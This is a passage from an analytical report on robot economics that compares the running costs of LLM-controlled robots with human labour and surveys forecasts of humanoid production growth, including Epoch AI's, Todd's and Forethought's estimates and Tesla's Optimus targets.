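| GPT-6 Astra, high effort, ultrafast service | $4.51 | $0.38 | $4.89 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has by far the lowest model cost, but it is no cheaper overall than Claude Opus 5.5 because the robot works more slowly with it. If a person needs ten seconds for such a subtask, the labor costs about 7 cents at $26 an hour, so the cheapest of these combinations costs about 25 times as much. Even if the models were free, the robot time with Opus 5.5 would cost eight times as much as the person.

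Running the model costs much less if a robot learns a task once and reuses what it learned. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), language models learned 50 simulated tasks and kept written notes on each. Learning all the tasks and then making 1,000 attempts cost between $308 and $1,911, depending on the model, or 31 cents to $1.91 per attempt. Most of that money went to the attempts, because each one still required calls to the model, about 55 with the strongest model.

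Moving more of the work into ordinary code lowers the cost further. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) compares ways of building the software through which a language model controls a robot. Learning a simulated task cost $7.72 with one version of the paper's method and $403 with a competing method called RHO. Either sum would be negligible for a factory that repeats a job 100,000 times, but significant for a household robot that meets a new chore every day. Neither paper measured costs on a real robot at work.

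A specialised model at $3 an hour, the price Dream Labs advertises, would raise the $43 example to about $50 and add more than a quarter to the hourly cost of the $20,000 robot. As robots get cheaper, the software and the supervisor will make up most of the hourly cost.

### Night shifts and software updates

The usual reply to these figures is that robots can work at night. *Models Matter* estimates that a single arm working at a quarter of a person's speed for 24 hours a day does about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift. Two arms do as much as one and a half to two people. The paper puts the cost of the whole system at $60,000, and its electricity figures imply about 20,000 hours of use. That comes to about $12 for the work a person does in an hour, excluding interest, upkeep and supervision.

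Running at night lowers the hourly cost of expensive robots most. Doubling the hours to 8,000 a year cuts the hourly cost of the $100,000 robot from $43 to $30, but that of the $20,000 robot only from $22 to $20, because someone still has to supervise it at night. These savings assume that the robot lasts three years however many hours it runs. If it wears out after 12,000 hours, it would need replacing after 18 months, and most of the saving would disappear.

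The buyer also needs enough work to keep the robot busy at night. Sankar points out that a robot able to work 20 hours a day may end up in a warehouse that runs one shift in February, and Agility can't change the warehouse's schedule. An empty building at night can also help, because a slow robot gets in nobody's way and stops less often for people.

A second reply is that robots could fill jobs that employers can't. Bank of America's analysts argue that ageing workforces, labour shortages and high staff turnover will make humanoids attractive before they match human ability, according to Fortune (2026). If a warehouse can't find anyone for the night shift, the relevant comparison is between the robot's cost and the value of the orders the warehouse fails to ship. This is a good argument for some buyers, but a shortage at $26 an hour may disappear at $32, so the wage that would attract a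 worker limits how much the robot can be worth.

The strongest reply is that software updates can make the robot faster, since speed is the assumption that affects the cost most. If a robot starts at half a person's speed and improves steadily to full speed over its three-year life, it averages 75% of a person's speed, and the cost in the example falls from $43 to about $29. One of RobotEra's logistics robots handled about 100 items an hour when it started at a real site and 1,200 after half a year of adjustment, 虎嗅网 reports.

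That improvement took engineers six months, and nobody has published what their time cost. A company with 1,000 identical robots could spread that expense much more thinly than a company with ten. Updates also won't eliminate the G1's rest breaks.

虎嗅网 found no customer that had published a robot's price, productive hours, human interventions and savings all for the same project. Agility now has to report its finances every quarter, and those reports will show whether customers renew their leases. Its largest contract runs for three years, long enough for the customer to learn how fast the robots work and how much help they need.

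## How fast robot production could grow

An AI company can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers within a day, but factories have to build every robot separately, with its own motors, gearboxes and hands. Companies shipped about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. If shipments kept growing at that rate, the total would reach a million by about 2029. Growth may slow, because most buyers so far want humanoids for shows, research and greeting visitors, and those uses won't require millions of machines.

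### Who buys humanoids

The market research firm Counterpoint Research put humanoid robot installations in 2025 at 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), though others count differently. The table combines figures from Fortune (2026), Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), ChinaTechNews (2026) and the Chinese trade site CNMRA.

| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
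| Counterpoint | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | |
| IDC | | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | About 20,000 | Over 30,000 |

The alliance's count for the first half of 2026 is more than 50% above the lowest count, even though it covers only makers in China. The firms probably disagree about which machines count as humanoids. Their growth estimates are closer, ranging from nearly fourfold to just over fivefold in a year.

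Few of these robots work in factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19% were for guiding and serving visitors, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses. TechNode (2026) reports that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments, but a category that broad may include robots that companies rent out for performances.

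Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter. Most of the increase came from parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The market shares in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) imply that UBTECH shipped about 3,200 humanoids in the quarter, compared with about 1,000 in the whole first half. UBTECH's increase makes up more than half of the rise in world shipments over an average quarter earlier in the year. Infox.ru credits a new UBTECH series designed to interact with visitors, so one popular product can still move the world total. AGIBOT, the largest maker, shipped slightly fewer than in its average quarter.

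### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), Denain and Rivière, the Epoch AI researchers who had assessed robots on 14 tasks, asked what would happen to production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand became almost unlimited. They started with how fast output was already growing.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
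|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued to 2031, annual production would reach about 75 million. Denain and Rivière distrust that figure because the trend starts from a tiny base and few buyers use the robots for productive work. They trust the quadruped trend more because customers buy those robots for inspection and security.

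They then looked for cases where a sudden need sped up the manufacture of complicated goods. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after each shock.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
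| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Small piloted attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Epoch AI uses a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the highest and lowest cases. In its scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world would be building 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. The speed-ups raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, and three years of such growth would bring output to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

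Most of this growth comes from the starting trend, since 2.5-fold growth a year would by itself take output from 200,000 to 3.2 million in three years. If humanoid production had been growing as slowly as robotic arm production before the surge, the same speed-ups would bring output to only about 0.7 to 2.8 million.

Shipments since April fit the first part of the scenario. In the third quarter, companies shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, they need to double that rate about every ten months, which is slower than their growth so far.

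### Factories, gearboxes and magnets

Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if funding is not a constraint. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. New factories in the West usually take at least two years, though converting a car plant can take six to ten months.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of floor space on RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory, which builds 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. Epoch AI assumes the factory could realistically build about 6,000 a year. At that output per square foot, building 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or some 20 very large factories, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

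The staffing figure looks low. Agility plans 500 staff for RoboFab, and the same ratio of staff to floor area across 110 million square feet comes to almost 800,000 people. Larger factories should need fewer workers per robot, but the estimate leaves out everyone who makes the parts. Even 800,000 is under 1% of China's manufacturing workforce, so hiring is unlikely to stop the expansion there.

The supply of parts is a tighter limit. Epoch AI divided the world's current output of each component by the number in one humanoid, assuming that no other industry used any.

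| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Gearboxes come first because a humanoid needs one at nearly every major joint. The table is based on an assumed 22 per robot, made up of six planetary gearboxes, four cycloidal ones and 12 strain wave gears. Hands with many motorised joints could triple that total.

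Gearbox makers can expand because their work needs micrometre accuracy but no clean rooms. Epoch AI expects their output to quadruple by 2030 without a surge in demand, and to grow 10-fold to 30-fold with one. Its final estimate for the end of 2030 is therefore lower than the estimate from wartime comparisons. It considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but thinks more than 15 million would require unusual luck. It gives 8 to 15 million for quadrupeds, which are simpler.

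General-purpose robots can also be arms, which start from an output about 36 times that of humanoids. Applying the same wartime speed-ups to arms gives roughly 2.4 to 9 million a year by the end of 2030. But arms need gearboxes too. If each has six, the world's current output of strain wave and cycloidal gears would supply about 2.3 million arms, with none left for humanoids.

Magnet supply may influence where companies build robots more than how many they build. At 3.5 kg of neodymium magnets each, a million humanoids would need 3,500 tonnes, less than 2% of the more than 200,000 tonnes the world makes in a year. Ten million would need about a sixth. China makes most of these magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for dysprosium, terbium and magnets that contain them. A licensing delay can stop a factory in Texas without affecting one in Shanghai. Musk said in April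 that the rules had affected Optimus. China announced wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also said in an earnings call transcribed by AllMind that without Terafab, a planned chip project, Tesla "simply won't have enough AI chips" to scale up Optimus. He was promoting the project at the time.

Replacing worn-out hands and installing robots could also limit growth, and both take more work as the number of robots rises. If robot hands last as long as makers now advertise, a million warehouse robots would wear out more than five million pairs a year, even if nobody bought another robot. AGIBOT's first factory workstation took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). If every robot took one to two weeks to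 install, a million of them would occupy 20,000 to 40,000 installation teams for a year. Language models that follow new instructions without new training data could shorten installation.

### Todd's cost estimate

Production could also grow because robots become cheaper. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay on the website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, borrows a learning rate from solar energy, where costs fell about 20% each time production doubled:

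cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^*n*

Todd starts with a $100,000 humanoid and output of 10,000 a year. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%, multiplying output by 1,000, which takes about ten doublings, would reduce the cost to about $10,700, roughly what it costs to make a car. A humanoid contains about a tenth of a car's material, so Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to $1,000–$2,000.

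The answer depends heavily on the learning rate, which Todd says ranges from 5% to 40% in other industries. After ten doublings, a 5% rate gives $59,900, a 10% rate $34,900 and a 40% rate about $600.

Todd also applies the learning rate to annual output, whereas learning rates apply to cumulative output, meaning all the units ever built. This makes little difference while production grows steadily. If output doubles every year from 10,000 to 10 million, cumulative output also grows about 1,000-fold, from roughly 20,000 to 20 million. It matters once growth stops. If production then stayed at 10 million a year for ten more years, cumulative output would still rise almost sixfold, and a 20% learning rate would cut the cost further, to about $6,000.

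The early evidence is roughly consistent with a 20% learning rate. Running Epoch AI's trend backwards suggests that companies had built about 5,000 humanoids by the start of 2025, and Counterpoint's counts put the total at about 43,000 by mid-2026, or three doublings. Over about 18 months, the price of Unitree's G1 fell by roughly 45%, which would imply a rate of around 18%. But a price also reflects profit margins and competition, and the G1 is only one small robot. The parts for Agility's Digit have become more expensive with the heavier Digit 5. Agility builds few robots, and it doesn't automatically gain what Unitree learns from making thousands.

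Todd claims that converted car factories could build a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Car makers produce 90 million vehicles a year at about 1,500 kg each. Dividing that weight by 80 kg per robot, and assuming that half the capacity survives conversion, gives about 850 million robots. However, weight is a poor guide to what a car plant can make. Building a billion humanoids a year with 22 precision gearboxes each would take 22 billion gearboxes, about 1,300 times current world production. Todd acknowledges that parts such as sensors might become the bottleneck. Todd also calculates that without car factories, production that doubled every year would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

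### Robots that build robots

Neither Todd's 17 years nor Epoch AI's estimate accounts for robots helping to build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, focuses on this effect. If robots can do all the work of making robots, a larger robot population builds new robots faster.

Forethought expects growth to begin before such robots exist, with AI directing human workers. Better instruction might double each worker's output, better management might triple a firm's, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the workforce. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold. This stage needs only better software and willing people. It could also help with making gearboxes, since an AI might teach workers at a new factory what experienced machinists know.

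In the next stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought has two estimates of how long the robot population would then take to double. One is based on American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital. This suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. If AI directed the work better, that might fall to a year or less.

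The other method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to one to two years because rapid growth also requires new factories, then lowers it to about a year because cheap AI would replace engineers and managers.

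Present-day robots are far from this. The $100,000 robot in the earlier cost example, working at half a person's speed, replaces about $49,000 of American warehouse labour a year, but supervision, upkeep and power take about $42,000 of that. It would take nearly 14 years to earn back its price but lasts only three, so such robots could not pay for their own replacement. A $20,000 robot at the same speed would take about 16 months. If one person could also supervise 50 of these cheaper robots, and they finished 99% of their work, each would take five months. Reliability would limit the feedback loop well before factory capacity did.

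Forethought also expects each doubling to take less time than the last, because robots become easier to make. It thinks the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. For the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings, which is close to Todd's 20% learning rate. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate then doubled every three doublings, going from one million robots to 100 million would take 3.8 years, instead of 6.6 years at a constant rate. Forethought thinks doubling might eventually take only weeks or days, as it does for rats and fruit flies.

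This calculation ignores resource shortages, as Forethought says. It also depends on robots doing all the work, and building a humanoid includes the jobs robots do worst, such as threading cables through a forearm and fitting gears a few millimetres wide. Partial automation helps less. If robots did 90% of the labour and people still did the rest, the same number of people could produce at most ten times as much.

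### Tesla's targets and results

Tesla has repeatedly missed its production targets for its Optimus robot. In January 2025, Musk predicted that Tesla would make about 10,000 that year, according to Electrek. In March, Tesla announced a goal of at least 5,000. By the summer, it had given up on making thousands, and problems with the hand were a major reason, as Sun (2025) reports. Omdia, quoted by Fortune, counted a few hundred at most for the year. In January 2026, Musk admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

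Tesla raised production of its Optimus robot from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 and eventually 20,000, or about a million a year. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing, training and data collection, and plans to sell a different version. Hands break, parts arrive misaligned, and suppliers struggle to maintain quality at high volume.

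Trackers that count shipments may miss robots like these. Tesla isn't in the top five of Counterpoint's third-quarter ranking, though making several hundred robots a week for the whole quarter would probably have put it ahead of Galbot, which came fifth with about 800.

Musk now expects to build a useful Optimus at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, notes that Musk did not say how many robots and that Tesla's report still shows a dash for Optimus capacity.

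Chinese makers have missed targets too, though they ship far more. In July 2026 AGIBOT expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during the year. It had shipped about 14,300 humanoids by the end of September, according to Counterpoint, so to meet its target it would need to ship more than five times as many in the last quarter as in the third. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts the company's total production to date at 20,000.

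Analysts' forecasts have instead been too low. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected sales of around 28,000 humanoid robots in China in 2026. If China took the 78% share of shipments that IDC found for the first half, it had already passed that number by September. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) forecast in July that Chinese shipments would roughly double this year, while Counterpoint expects the world total to triple. Companies gain from announcing large numbers to investors, so the industry total has been easier to predict than any single company's output.

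### Years to a million and to a hundred million

The table shows how long it would take to build one million and 100 million humanoids in total, counting from the end of 2026. It assumes companies ship 54,000 this year, bringing the total to about 75,000.

| Growth in output per year | Where that rate comes from | One million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Industrial robots, 2015–2025 | 10 years | 58 years |
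| 30% | Collaborative robots, 2018–2024 | 6 years | 23 years |
| 100% | Tesla's cars in many of its early years | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 210% | Humanoids in 2026, Counterpoint's forecast | 2.2 years | 6.3 years |

Reaching a million robots in use takes between two and ten years, but the dates for reaching 100 million range from 2033 to 2085. Short working lives widen the gap between slow and fast growth. If robots lasted only three years, reaching a million would take 22 years instead of ten at 9% growth, but only a few weeks longer than the table shows if production doubled every year.

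The growth in the fastest row would also strain the supply of parts. By the time companies had built 100 million humanoids, they would be making about 68 million a year, and gearbox output would have had to double every year for six years. If humanoid production doubled every year, gearbox output would need to grow by about 50% a year for a decade, which is hard but less extreme than the growth in rubber output during the war.

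Most forecasts fall between the 30% and 100% rows. IDC (2026) expects shipments to grow about 75% a year from the 2026 level, to more than 510,000 a year by 2030.

### Demand before usefulness

A serious objection to every row of that table is that nobody will buy millions of robots that can't do the work. Todd concedes that demand will be lower if robots perform badly, and Epoch AI's scenario assumes that they have become capable. IDC found that more than 85% of humanoids went into performances, education, data collection and guided tours. AGIBOT may have nearly 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, according to Infox.ru, but the number of theme parks limits this kind of demand.

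Factory capacity doesn't seem to limit robot production today. IDC projected that several leading companies would each be able to build tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026, but the whole industry will probably ship about 54,000. Makers appear to have built capacity ahead of orders.

Robots can sell before they can do everything. Quadrupeds can't do most human jobs, but Chinese makers cut the price by more than 90% compared with Boston Dynamics' machines, and companies now make 81,000 a year for inspection and security. Humanoids could find similar niches. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to regular work in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. Counterpoint expects factories and warehouses, which are still mostly running pilots, to buy more in the first half of 2027. Infox.ru says Toyota plans to deploy 400,000 humanoids across its plants, though it gives no deadline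 or supplier. An order of that size would be more than ten times this year's shipments to September.

Demand could also grow faster than factories can increase production, since language models went from almost no ability to control robots to leading a benchmark in about two months. Buyers would turn first to ordinary robot arms, because companies already make about 600,000 a year. Humanoids would be much scarcer. The 54,000 built in 2026 could replace about one in 2,000 of China's factory workers if they worked two shifts at half a person's speed.
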